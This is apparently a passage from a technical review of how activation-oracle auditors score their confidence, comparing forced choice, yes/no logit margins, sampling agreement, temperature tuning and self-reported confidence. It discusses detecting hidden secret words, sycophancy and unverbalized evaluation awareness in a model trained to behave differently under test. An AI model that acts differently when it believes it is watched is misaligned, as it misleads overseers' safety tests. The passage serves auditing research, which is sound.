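|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.078 | 0.940 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.080 | 0.936 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.090 | 0.922 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.131 | 0.959 |

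If an auditor keeps only the more confident half of the answers, at least 90% of them are correct on every oracle. Calibration is decent but not excellent. On Gemma-2-9B, forced choice has a higher ECE than the answer probability (0.090 against 0.037), but it is far more useful because it is correct much more often and ranks its answers much better.

To find out where the extra correct answers come from, Torrielli and colleagues looked at the samples where the free-text answer was wrong. In 98% to 100% of them, the oracle named none of the 20 words. It wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", or nothing. Forced choice gave the right word in 40% of these samples on Qwen3-8B, 39% on Qwen3.6-27B, 48% on Gemma-2-9B and 32% on Gemma-3-27B. Random guessing from the list would be right about 5% of the time.

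Forced choice can also find words that repeated sampling misses. In 44% to 64% of samples, depending on the oracle, none of twenty random answers named the secret word. Forced choice found it in 23% to 30% of those cases. So an oracle's probabilities can contain information about the target that seldom or never appears in its written answers. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* suggested this earlier, based on a multiple-choice test with only 15 samples.

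On three of the oracles, these recovered words account for almost the entire gain, so forced choice must keep nearly all the answers that free text already had right. On Gemma-3-27B, free text is right on 43% of samples and forced choice recovers about another 18%, which should bring the accuracy to 61%, but the reported accuracy is 55%. Forced choice must therefore have replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one in about 6% of samples, possibly because the forced word differs in form from what the oracle would write, for instance in capitalization.

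### Surface form competition

Torrielli and colleagues attribute the gain to surface form competition, a term from *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021). A surface form is a particular string, such as "computer" or "PC". A model's probabilities over all possible strings add up to one, so more probability for one string leaves less for the others, even those that mean the same thing.

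Holtzman and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice question about what someone should use to submerge themselves in water. The options include "Puddle" and the sensible answer, "Whirlpool bath". A language model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", which is a good answer but not an option. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase and gets little, so it can score lower than "Puddle" even though the model gives a similar answer high probability. Generic replies such as "I don't know" also take probability from the options.

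In the benchmark, the correct word competes for probability mostly with generic replies, such as "secret" when the word is "blue", rather than with synonyms. Forced choice helps so much because it removes these generic replies from consideration, but it doesn't solve the problem of synonyms. Suppose an oracle gives "rock" 0.04, "stone" 0.05 and "ship" 0.06, and only "rock" and "ship" are on the list. Forced choice picks "ship" with a confidence of 0.60, although the oracle gives more probability to the idea of a rock. This may be rare on the benchmark, because the secret words are common nouns with few close synonyms. It would be a bigger problem for a list of hidden objectives, each of which can be phrased in many ways.

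Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, give a simple test for whether synonyms could have changed the choice. Let M be the total probability of all the listed answers before normalization, and let p₁ and p₂ be the two highest probabilities among them. Synonyms cannot have changed the choice if

1 − M < p₁ − p₂

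The left side is all the probability outside the list. If it is smaller than the gap between the top two candidates, giving all of it to the second would not put that candidate ahead. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, for example, 0.10 is left over and the gap is 0.20, so "whirlpool bath" stays first. In the invented case with "blue", 0.92 is outside the list and the gap is 0.05, so the test can't rule out a change in the top candidate, although most of the 0.92 probably belongs to replies that are not synonyms of any candidate.

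Listing the options in the prompt is one way to raise M. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that with the options and two worked examples in the prompt, synonyms could have affected at most 5% of the predictions of models trained to follow instructions. But a higher M did not always improve accuracy, and showing the options substantially reduced accuracy for some models trained only to predict the next token.

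Holtzman and colleagues instead correct for how common each answer is to begin with. They divide the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a short neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:". This keeps a phrase like "whirlpool bath" from scoring low just because it is rare. On the largest version of GPT-3, the correction raised accuracy from 61% to 67% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, but lowered it from 74% to 63% on the easier half of a school science test.

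For an activation oracle, the natural baseline would be the candidate's probability for the same question with no activation injected. If "song" has a probability of 0.03 with or without the target's activations, the activations provide no evidence for it. If "blue" rises from 0.001 to 0.02, they provide a lot of evidence for it, even though "blue" is still less probable than "song". Torrielli and colleagues normalize the raw probabilities without correcting for a baseline. Dividing each candidate's probability by its baseline would make the correction, but the resulting ratio can exceed one, so an auditor would still have to convert it into a confidence.

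### When the right answer is not on the list

Forced choice always returns a candidate. This is harmless if the right answer is on the list, but an auditor often doesn't know whether it is, or whether the target is hiding anything.

Normalization keeps the ratios between candidates but discards their total probability. In the invented case, "blue", "ship" and "rock" had probabilities of 0.06, 0.01 and 0.01, so "blue" got a confidence of 0.75. If the same words have probabilities of 0.003, 0.0005 and 0.0005 for a target with no secret, "blue" still gets 0.75, even though the total has fallen from 0.08 to 0.004. If the secret is "blue" but the auditor leaves it off the list, "ship" and "rock" get 0.50 each. A word that is alone on the list always gets 1.00.

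Every target in the benchmark hides one of the 20 listed words, so neither case was part of the test. The low calibration errors therefore apply only when the auditor already knows that one of the candidates is right.

A model that is well calibrated when a list contains a correct option may still be confident when the list contains none. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three commercial decision models, which return a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. When exactly one option was correct, their ECE was between 0.01 and 0.14. When no option was correct, as with a set of software tools that were all unsuited to the request, two of the three models still picked an option from every list, with an average confidence between 0.49 and 0.87.

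Adding a "none of the above" option may not be enough. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about videos and found that removing the correct option barely lowered their confidence in the option they chose. When "None of the above" was available, they gave it very little probability. For an oracle, "none of the above" is also an unlikely string after the question "What is the secret word?", whether or not it is true.

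M, the total that normalization discards, is a more promising warning sign. It was twenty times lower in the invented case where the target had no secret. However, M can also be low when forced choice is right, because many of the words that forced choice recovers come from samples where the oracle would have written "secret". Only a test could show whether some threshold on M separates these cases from those where the target has no secret.

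The benchmark's targets would make such a test easy. Researchers could remove each target's own word from its list and measure how much the confidence falls. They could also run the oracle on the original chat model, which has no secret word, and count how often forced choice gives some candidate a high score.

A list with several right answers causes the opposite problem. Because the confidences must add up to one, two true candidates have to split that total, possibly very unevenly. Munot gave the decision models lists of five identical copies of a correct option. The average gap between the highest and lowest confidence given to the copies ranged from 17 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. If a target had two hidden objectives, forced choice might give one of them nearly all the confidence, so a low score for the other would be poor evidence that it was absent.

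### Yes/no questions

One way to let several candidates be true is to ask about each one separately. A yes/no question is a forced choice with only two candidates, and the oracle's preference between them depends on two logits. A logit is the raw score that a model computes for a token before it converts all the scores into probabilities. The yes/no margin m is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", and normalizing over the two answers gives

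confidence in "Yes" = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The written answer depends only on whether the margin m is above or below zero, so it doesn't show how far m is from zero. Suppose an oracle examines two replies from a target model for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The margin is −1.5 for the first reply and −4 for the second. The oracle writes "No" both times, but the confidence in "Yes" is 0.18 for the first and 0.02 for the second. An auditor who can investigate only one reply should choose the first.

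Earlier tests had found oracles close to chance at detecting sycophancy. Bauer and colleagues found that on a task of this kind, the original Qwen3-8B oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83. Oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question, so the written answers carry almost no information, but the margin still tends to be higher when the target is being sycophantic. Bauer and colleagues also found that AUROC varied less than accuracy when they reworded the question, and they recommend AUROC for yes/no tasks.

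However, the auditor needs a threshold to classify a single reply, and zero is clearly the wrong one for this oracle. Finding a better threshold requires labeled examples, and so does turning the margin into a probability. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) measures language models' confidence from the probabilities of two answer letters, and treats the result as a probability of being correct only after recalibrating it on labeled items.

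Easy questions can also make yes/no confidences look better calibrated than they are. When Munot turned each list into separate yes/no questions, the ECE was between 0.03 and 0.09. But around half or more of the answers had a confidence below 0.1, and almost all of these concerned options that were plainly wrong. Without these low-confidence answers, the ECE rose to between 0.08 and 0.18. An audit that checks a long list of mostly false hypotheses could have the same problem, because the doubtful cases, which are the ones that matter, would hardly affect the average.

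### Evaluation or deployment

A harder test of fixed answers is detecting whether a model recognizes that it is being evaluated. Safety tests would be misleading if a model behaved well only during evaluation. Researchers usually look for explicit remarks in the model's written reasoning, but a model might recognize a test without mentioning it.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a test model for which the right answer is known. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on fictional documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to a response whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most remarks about evaluation from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol. The symbol's presence or absence served as a label for each prompt.

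Donnelly and colleagues gave the oracle an activation from before the symbol appeared and asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. They recorded the difference between the logits of "evaluation" and "deployment". Language models can favor an option because of where it appears in the question, so the researchers asked with the options in both orders and also averaged the two differences, which gave three readouts. They did this with and without an instruction to reply with one of the two words, and with activations from three depths, for a total of 18 readouts.

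The results were weak. The best readout used an activation at 75% of the target's depth, from the token just before its reasoning began. It had a median AUROC of 0.632 across four sets of prompts: 0.716 on reasoning problems, 0.702 and 0.517 on two sets designed to study evaluation awareness, and 0.562 on real conversations with users. These scores overstate what an auditor could expect, because Donnelly and colleagues chose the readout for its high score on these same prompts.

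They also repeated the test with the oracle's adapter switched off, which leaves an ordinary chat model with an activation added to its input. The same readout then had a median AUROC of 0.362. The ordinary model's best result among the 18 readouts was 0.580, so training it as an oracle had added little. The readout that scored 0.362 still carries some signal, because reversing its sign would raise the AUROC to 0.638, slightly higher than the oracle's best result. However, an auditor without labels would have no reason to reverse it.

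The oracle's own score also changed direction between token positions. On one of the evaluation-awareness sets, its AUROC was 0.702 just before the reasoning and 0.332 at its start, so the same logit difference went from favoring the right answer to favoring the wrong one within a few tokens. An auditor who looked at only one position could be confident in the wrong answer.

The two options may cause part of the difficulty. When Donnelly and colleagues told the target that it was in deployment, it still added the symbol to 98% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When they told it that this was not an evaluation, the rate fell to 0.1%. For this target, "deployment" is apparently not the opposite of "evaluation", and a forced choice between the two words can't represent a belief that both apply.

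The activations may also have contained little relevant information. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on activations, reached a median AUROC of 0.661 at the same position. The best result, 0.717, came from the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write later. None of the three methods was reliable across all four sets of prompts. Unlike the fixed secret that shapes every hint in the secret-word task, recognition of a test varies from prompt to prompt, and the target may not have reached a conclusion by the time the oracle gets its activation.

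## Sampling: how often the same answer comes back

Sampling agreement measures how often the same answer comes back, whatever its wording. This avoids a limitation of likelihood, which scores only one wording at a time.

Torrielli and colleagues collect k = 20 random replies to each question and reduce each reply to one word. If a₁ to a₂₀ are those words and â is the most common one, then

confidence in â = (number of aᵢ equal to â) / k

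This takes twenty generations instead of one, but it doesn't require labeled examples, a list of candidates or access to the oracle's probabilities.

This method, called "the bootstrap" in the benchmark, is separate from the bootstrap resampling used for the error bars, which redraws from existing results and needs no new replies from the oracle.

The benchmark treats an empty reply as an answer, so twenty empty replies would count as full agreement. An auditor would discard that result, so the benchmark may slightly understate how useful agreement is in practice.

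### Self-consistency and semantic uncertainty

Sampling agreement is a short form of self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. In self-consistency, a language model solves a problem several times by different chains of reasoning, and the most common final answer is selected. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, notes that the method was meant to raise accuracy. Others later used the size of the majority as a measure of confidence, for example to decide when to pass a question to a more expensive model.

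Voting among an activation oracle's sampled replies gives a measure of confidence but doesn't raise accuracy. On all four oracles, the most common answer among twenty replies at the default setting is right about as often as the single reply the oracle gives without randomness, with a difference of about one percentage point or less.

Counting is harder when answers are longer than a word, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar addressed this in their work on semantic uncertainty. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) describes their method. A second model checks whether two replies imply each other, and if they do, they go into the same cluster. The share of replies in the largest cluster then measures sampling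 agreement by meaning instead of wording.

Kuhn and colleagues used a different summary of the clusters, the semantic entropy:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the probability of cluster j, estimated as its share of the replies. Entropy is 0 when all replies mean the same and grows as they spread out. If ten of twenty replies name "blue" and the other ten name "ship", agreement is 0.50 and entropy is 0.69. If the other ten each name a different word, agreement is still 0.50 but entropy is 1.84. Entropy therefore distinguishes one common alternative from many rare ones, but unlike agreement it can't be read directly as the probability of an answer. Neither measure works well for long explanations, because two replies can agree on one claim and differ on the next, so methods for long text measure agreement on each claim separately.

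### Why agreement might equal the chance of being right

Interpreting an agreement rate as the probability that an answer is correct takes two steps. The first is to use the answer's share of the replies to estimate the probability that the model gives that answer, in any wording. This step is uncontroversial, apart from sampling noise and mistakes in grouping the replies.

The second step is to assume that an answer with a probability of 0.70 is right 70% of the time, which sampling does not guarantee. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes agreement as a measure of how strongly a model favors its answer, which tends to track correctness but is not a probability of being correct. Agreement matches that probability only if the oracle's replies vary about as much as its error rate warrants.

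In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why an answer's frequency might match its accuracy in ordinary language models. Suppose a model gives its most common answer a probability of 0.7 on some group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could predict its training text better by lowering that probability, so training should remove the gap. But this works only if the model can estimate, before it writes the first token, how its answers will be distributed, because it needs that estimate to determine which probabilities to lower.

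More than 650 experiments tested the idea, with 50 replies to each question. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were almost all well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Chat models were often overconfident. In one family of models with the same base, fine-tuning on example replies did little harm to calibration, but further training toward preferred replies made it much worse. Models were also poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step, sometimes because their answers agreed less often than their accuracy warranted. On school math problems, the base models' most common answer was almost always right, but only a weak plurality of replies gave it.

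An activation oracle is a chat model further trained on about a million examples with given answers. On this theory, that training should improve calibration on questions like those examples. The secret-word task is unlike them, so there is no strong reason to expect calibration on it without testing.

### How temperature changes agreement

The auditor can adjust how much the replies vary. Before a language model converts its logits into probabilities, it divides them by a number T, the temperature. If an option has probability p at T = 1, its probability at another temperature is

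p_T = p^(1/T) / Σ q^(1/T)

where the sum runs over the probabilities q of all the options. Suppose three one-token answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 0.5 these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The order stays the same, but the expected agreement on the first answer ranges from 78% to 47%.

Only at T = 1 do the replies follow the oracle's own probabilities. At other temperatures, agreement estimates an altered set of probabilities, which may nevertheless be closer to the oracle's accuracy. The benchmark gives the following ECEs for sampling agreement with twenty replies:

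| Temperature | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.334 | 0.479 | 0.613 | 0.453 |
| 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.327 | 0.480 | 0.362 |
| 0.7 | 0.097 | 0.218 | 0.338 | 0.260 |
| 1.0 | **0.057** | 0.147 | 0.177 | 0.134 |
| 1.3 | 0.076 | 0.125 | 0.079 | **0.117** |
| 1.5 | 0.083 | 0.103 | 0.054 | 0.131 |
| 1.75 | – | 0.097 | **0.040** | – |
| 2.0 | – | **0.077** | 0.050 | – |

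Agreement is a poor confidence signal at low temperatures on every oracle because the replies hardly vary, whether they are right or wrong. On Gemma-2-9B at T = 0.3, agreement is too high in every bin and averages 83%, although only 22% of the answers are correct. The best temperature is 1.0 for Qwen3-8B, 1.3 for Gemma-3-27B, 1.75 for Gemma-2-9B and 2.0 for Qwen3.6-27B. The true optimum for Qwen3.6-27B may be higher, because Torrielli and colleagues tried no temperature above 2.0.

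They recommend T = 1.0 when no labeled examples are available. Its highest ECE across the four oracles is 0.177, lower than the highest ECE of any other free-text method. This compares only worst cases, and the answer probability, which needs only one generation, is better calibrated than agreement at T = 1.0 on both Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-2-9B. T = 1.3 would be a better default by the same standard, because its highest ECE is 0.125, but it is unclear whether that would also hold for a fifth oracle.

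Better calibration can come with worse discrimination. On Qwen3.6-27B, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2.0 lowers ECE from 0.327 to 0.077, but it also lowers AUROC from 0.864 to 0.770 and accuracy from 23% to 17%. For that model, the lower temperature is better for an auditor who only wants to know which readouts to check first. On Gemma-2-9B, by contrast, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 increases AUROC from 0.617 to 0.748.

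Lamb and colleagues found that tuning the temperature usually improved both properties in three ordinary chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They chose the temperature that made the reference answers most probable on a set of labeled questions, and this generally worked better than the fixed values of 0.5 and 1.0 common in earlier work. For one Qwen model, tuning raised the AUROC of semantic entropy (with cluster shares as the probabilities) from 0.77 at T = 1 to 0.85 on trivia questions, and from 0.57 to 0.78 on questions about a given passage.

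### Tuning the temperature on five known words

Torrielli and colleagues use a simpler rule. They run the oracle on a few targets whose secret words they know, at each temperature on the list, and pick the temperature at which the mean agreement is closest to the oracle's accuracy. For example, they would pick T = 1.3 if the oracle were right on about 43% of these samples and the mean agreement were 0.60 at T = 1.0, 0.45 at T = 1.3 and 0.36 at T = 1.5.

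To test the rule, they drew 1, 5 or 10 of the 20 words at random, used those to choose the temperature, and measured the ECE on the remaining words. They repeated this 200 times. On Gemma-3-27B, the average ECE was 0.135 at the default temperature, 0.127 with one labeled word, 0.124 with five and 0.122 with ten. The best temperature on the list gives 0.117, so tuning on five words gets more than half of the possible improvement, which is small. The possible improvement is much larger on Gemma-2-9B, where the ECE can fall from 0.177 to 0.040. On Qwen3-8B, tuning can't help because the default is already the best value.

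Five labeled words require five target models, each with its own known secret. Each target contributes 300 samples in the benchmark, for a total of 1,500. With twenty replies per sample, that makes 30,000 replies per temperature.

Equal averages also don't guarantee calibration, because agreement that is too low for some words can offset agreement that is too high for others. Something like this probably happens on Gemma-3-27B, where no temperature brings the ECE below 0.117. Changing the temperature can raise or lower agreement overall, but it can't raise agreement for easy words while lowering it for hard ones.

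### How many replies are enough

An agreement rate from a finite number of replies is noisy. If an answer's true share is p, the standard error of its observed share is

√(p(1 − p) / k)

For a true share of 0.75, the standard error is 0.10 with twenty replies, 0.14 with ten and 0.25 with three. Twenty replies are therefore enough to distinguish the 75% and 10% of the two "blue" readouts, but not 75% from 65%. Halving the error takes four times as many replies.

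Small samples also make agreement too high on average. With k = 3, the most common answer makes up at least one third of the replies, so the confidence can't fall below one third even if all three replies differ. On Qwen3.6-27B, the most common answer is right only 11% of the time, so average confidence exceeds accuracy by at least about 0.22, and the ECE can't be lower than that.

Torrielli and colleagues recomputed the results from the first 3, 5 or 10 of the twenty replies, at the best temperature up to 1.5 for each oracle. Each cell gives the ECE, then the AUROC:

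| Replies | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.240, 0.808 | 0.313, 0.735 | 0.307, 0.698 | 0.223, 0.814 |
| 5 | 0.131, 0.823 | 0.204, 0.766 | 0.198, 0.745 | 0.110, 0.824 |
| 10 | 0.069, 0.835 | 0.131, 0.797 | 0.101, 0.739 | 0.097, 0.853 |
| 20 | 0.057, 0.829 | 0.103, 0.812 | 0.054, 0.748 | 0.117, 0.876 |

Discrimination is fairly good even with three replies, but calibration is not. Most of the improvement comes by k = 10, although going from ten replies to twenty still almost halves the ECE on Gemma-2-9B. On Gemma-3-27B, the extra ten replies slightly increase the ECE, which suggests that the upward bias at k = 10 was offsetting agreement that tended to be too low at that temperature. The best temperature therefore depends on the number of replies, so an auditor who plans to use ten replies should tune the temperature with ten.

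Accuracy also rises with k, from 29% to 40% on Qwen3-8B, because three replies often all differ, which makes the choice among them arbitrary. An auditor who can sample only a few replies should probably take the answer from a separate reply generated without randomness and use the others only to measure agreement with it.

Ordinary language models show a similar pattern. Lamb and colleagues varied the number of replies from 5 to 25 and found that calibration improved little after about ten, while AUROC hardly changed. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three models that reason at length before answering. On mathematics, the AUROC of agreement was 0.71 with two replies, 0.76 with five and 0.79 with eight. In the humanities it rose from 0.63 to 0.71. On average, the models' written confidence did better than agreement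 at each number of replies, and combining the two did best. Combining them is unlikely to help with current oracles, whose written confidence is almost uninformative.

Ten replies can miss rare answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) considers a simple model in which the second most common answer is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely, and so on. With more than four possible answers, the rarest appears less than once in ten replies on average. Missing rare answers affects entropy more than agreement, which depends only on the most common answer. An auditor also can't rule out a word just because it never came up.

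Sampling can stop early when the first few replies agree. In Ding's simulation, a rule that stops once there is a consensus used 20 replies on average instead of 50, with the same error rate for the majority answer. But stopping when agreement is high inflates the agreement rate, so that rate would need its own calibration.

### Keeping only the answers that recur

An auditor who doesn't need a probability can use agreement as a filter. Bauer and colleagues sample k replies and keep an answer only if at least a chosen share of the replies agree on it. On the secret-word task, accuracy without the filter was 46.6%. When they required eight of ten replies to agree, 94.3% of the remaining answers were correct, but only 19.4% of the items remained.

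Out of 100 items, the filter keeps about 19 answers, 18 correct and one wrong. It removes nearly all the errors, but also around 28 of the 47 correct answers. It is useful to an auditor who wants a few reliable leads, but is a poor way to show that a model is hiding nothing. Bauer and colleagues report that lowering the threshold gradually increases the number of answers kept and reduces precision.

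The cutoff is also imprecise, because ten replies give a noisy estimate of an answer's true share. An answer with a true share of 0.75 passes the eight-of-ten test about 53% of the time, compared with 93% for a share of 0.9 and 5% for a share of 0.5. Running the same audit twice would therefore give somewhat different lists of kept answers.

The filter result directly measures precision among the kept, high-agreement answers, where an ECE can hide errors. Suppose 5% of an oracle's answers have an agreement near 0.95 but only half of those are correct. This would add only about 0.02 to the ECE, but it would ruin an audit that relied on those answers.

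But the filter's 94.3% precision is an average over answers with eight, nine and ten matching replies, so it isn't the probability that a particular answer is right. Answers with eight matching replies may well be right less often. Precision also depends on how often the oracle is right before filtering. If the same shares of correct and incorrect answers passed the filter on an oracle with 22% accuracy, precision would be about 84%. A calibration study covers the whole range of agreement, so an auditor can estimate how reliable an answer with, say, 60% agreement is and choose a threshold based on how serious a mistake would be.

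### Errors that recur every time

Agreement can't reveal an error that the oracle makes in every reply. Such errors are common in ordinary language models. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 random replies all have the same meaning as the model's incorrect answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for separating correct answers from errors that varied between replies, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for separating them from self-consistent errors.

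That failure is nearly guaranteed by definition, since self-consistent errors have no variation to measure. More worryingly, larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer errors that varied across samples, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of mistakes as models get larger. Likelihood does not solve the problem, because the AUROC of answer probability also fell, to between 0.46 and 0.63.

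Ding found that on difficult science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's replies agreed in 77% of the results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model, reached that level of agreement less often but was about as accurate overall. Some of the agreement was unrelated to the content of the answers, since GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of the questions when Ding shuffled the options.

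Comparing two models may catch some of these errors. Tan and colleagues report that Llama3.1-70B consistently gave the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Ding found more overlap between GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They were both wrong on the same 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as often as their general preferences for certain answer letters would predict. An auditor could also compare two oracles trained on different data, but agreement would not rule out a shared error.

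Oracles seem to have this problem much less on the secret-word task. The filter results imply that only about 1% of all items were errors with at least eight matching replies, whereas errors with at least 80% agreement made up 37% of GPT-4.1's results on the science questions. The comparison is rough, because the science questions have only four options, which makes agreement easier. In the benchmark, agreement at T = 1.0 ranks correct answers above incorrect ones fairly well (AUROC 0.72 to 0.89). Torrielli and colleagues find that when an oracle merely copies a word from its own question or the target's prompt, agreement is usually still lower than for correct answers.

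How useful agreement is depends on the temperature. At T = 0.3, agreement on Gemma-2-9B barely separates right answers from wrong ones, and methods that sharpen the distribution further, such as power sampling, can repeat the same error in every run. Sampling more replies wouldn't help much, since at T = 1.0, none of the twenty replies contains the secret word for 72% to 83% of the incorrect majority answers, depending on the oracle.

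The secret-word task may also be unusually favorable to sampling, because an oracle that can't find the word can give many different wrong answers, and its errors tend to vary. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so repeated errors always match. An oracle that answers "No" to everything, as those built on Qwen models tend to, would show nearly perfect agreement even if the activations contained no relevant information.

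## Self-report: asking the readout how sure it is

An auditor can ask the oracle how sure it is, which may reveal in one reply what sampling takes many replies to show. This adds only one question and doesn't require a list of candidates or access to the oracle's probabilities.

### A number from 0 to 100

Torrielli and colleagues first ask the oracle the question about the target, and it answers without randomness, with the activations injected as usual. In a second message, they ask, "On a scale of 0 to 100, how confident are you?" The injection stays on during this reply, and the code divides the oracle's number by 100.

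A useful number requires two things. Information about the oracle's uncertainty must be available when it writes this second reply, and the number it writes must reflect that information. If either condition fails, the auditor gets an unreliable number and can't tell which one failed.

| Oracle | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 0.582 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 0.753 | 0.404 |
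| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 0.783 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 0.562 | 0.531 |

The written confidence is useless on all four oracles. The Gemma-2-9B oracle writes "100" on nearly every sample, and the others come close. A constant 100% would give an expected calibration error equal to the share of incorrect answers, and each oracle's error is within 0.02 of that share.

On Qwen3.6-27B, the AUROC is 0.404, so the oracle tends to write higher numbers when it is wrong. If it used only two numbers, it would be writing the higher one 19 percentage points more often after incorrect answers than after correct ones. An auditor who knew to reverse the order would get 0.596, still far below the 0.835 that answer probability gets on the same oracle.

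### Scoring five labels

Label scoring uses the same question but limits the oracle's reply to five labels. The second message contains the instruction "Reply with exactly one of: very low, low, medium, high, very high". With the injection still on, the code scores each label the same way forced choice scores candidate words, then applies a softmax to the labels' log-probabilities so that the scores sum to one.

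Torrielli and colleagues tried three ways to turn the five label probabilities into a single confidence score. The first assigns the labels the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and takes the expected value. The second uses the probability of "very high", and the third uses the combined probability of "high" and "very high".

Suppose an oracle's probabilities for the five labels, from "very low" to "very high", are 0.02, 0.03, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.60 after one answer, and 0.02, 0.05, 0.18, 0.35 and 0.40 after another. The expected values are 0.78 and 0.71, and the probabilities of "very high" are 0.60 and 0.40. If the oracle had to write the most likely label, it would write "very high" both times, and both measures of the difference would be lost. The same would happen with most benchmark samples, because "very high" is the most likely label on nearly all of them.

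Each cell in this table gives the ECE, then the AUROC:

| Oracle | Expected value | "Very high" | "High" or "very high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.440, 0.819 | 0.425, 0.812 | 0.548, 0.819 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.329, 0.819 | 0.069, 0.778 | 0.256, 0.801 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.463, 0.671 | 0.181, 0.635 | 0.391, 0.680 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.318, 0.821 | 0.088, 0.813 | 0.416, 0.815 |

All three versions rank answers much better than the written number does. The probability of "very high" has the lowest ECE of the three on every oracle, and on the two 27B oracles it has the lowest ECE of any method in the benchmark, including forced choice.

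That low ECE is probably luck. The probability of "very high" is the chance that the oracle gives that reply, and nothing makes it match the oracle's accuracy. Adding a sixth label, "extremely high", would take probability away from "very high" without making the oracle less reliable. On Qwen3.6-27B, the probability of "very high" averages at most 0.30, which happens to be close to the oracle's accuracy of 23%. On Qwen3-8B, it seems to average about 0.84, while the oracle's accuracy is 41%. An auditor without labeled answers couldn't tell which case applied to a new oracle.

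A low ECE also doesn't make self-report the better score overall. On both 27B oracles, sampling agreement at the default temperature has a lower Brier score (0.130 against 0.158, and 0.153 against 0.183) because it ranks answers better.

Label scoring lies between self-report and likelihood. The auditor asks the oracle how sure it is, but reads the answer from the probabilities of the labels and so needs access to them. Reading probabilities seems to matter more than replacing numbers with labels. If the oracle wrote its label, it would write "very high" almost every time, which would be as uninformative as the written number.

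### Is the signal inside, and does chat training hide it?

Torrielli and colleagues suggest that the contrast arises because chat training pushes written confidence toward high values whatever the question, while the activations retain a signal of uncertainty that affects the label probabilities. They did not test this by training a classifier on the oracle's own activations, so the evidence comes from ordinary language models.

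Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for accuracy and stated confidence separately in a model's activations. They used one prompt to have the model only answer a question, and another to have it only rate, from 0 to 100, its confidence that it could answer correctly. They then fitted linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of an activation's values, to activations from the end of each prompt. One probe predicted how often the model was right over 50 attempts, and the other predicted its stated confidence. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence on new questions.

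Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space. The cosine similarity between the directions for accuracy and stated confidence stayed below 0.04 in every layer, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. Sets of ten directions for each quantity gave a similar result, with average angles between 76° and 80°, compared with about 79° for random sets. These results suggest that an activation can shift toward "likely to be right" without changing the confidence the model states.

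This result counts against part of the proposed explanation because it comes from a base model, so stated confidence was already poorly related to accuracy before any chat training. Chat training does seem to raise stated confidence. The average was 88% for the chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 45% to 67% for their base versions, depending on the dataset. But the average for the chat version of Mistral-7B was only 63%, about the same as for its base version. Chat training can therefore explain why stated confidence is so high in some models, but not why it is so poorly related to accuracy.

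Miao and Ungar also found that the prompt affects how similar the direction from low to high stated confidence is to the direction from low to high accuracy. The similarity reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the same prompt also asked for a solution. An oracle rates its confidence after answering, which matches neither setup exactly, but a similar reversal might explain the AUROC of 0.404 on Qwen3.6-27B.

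### How large the gap is in ordinary models

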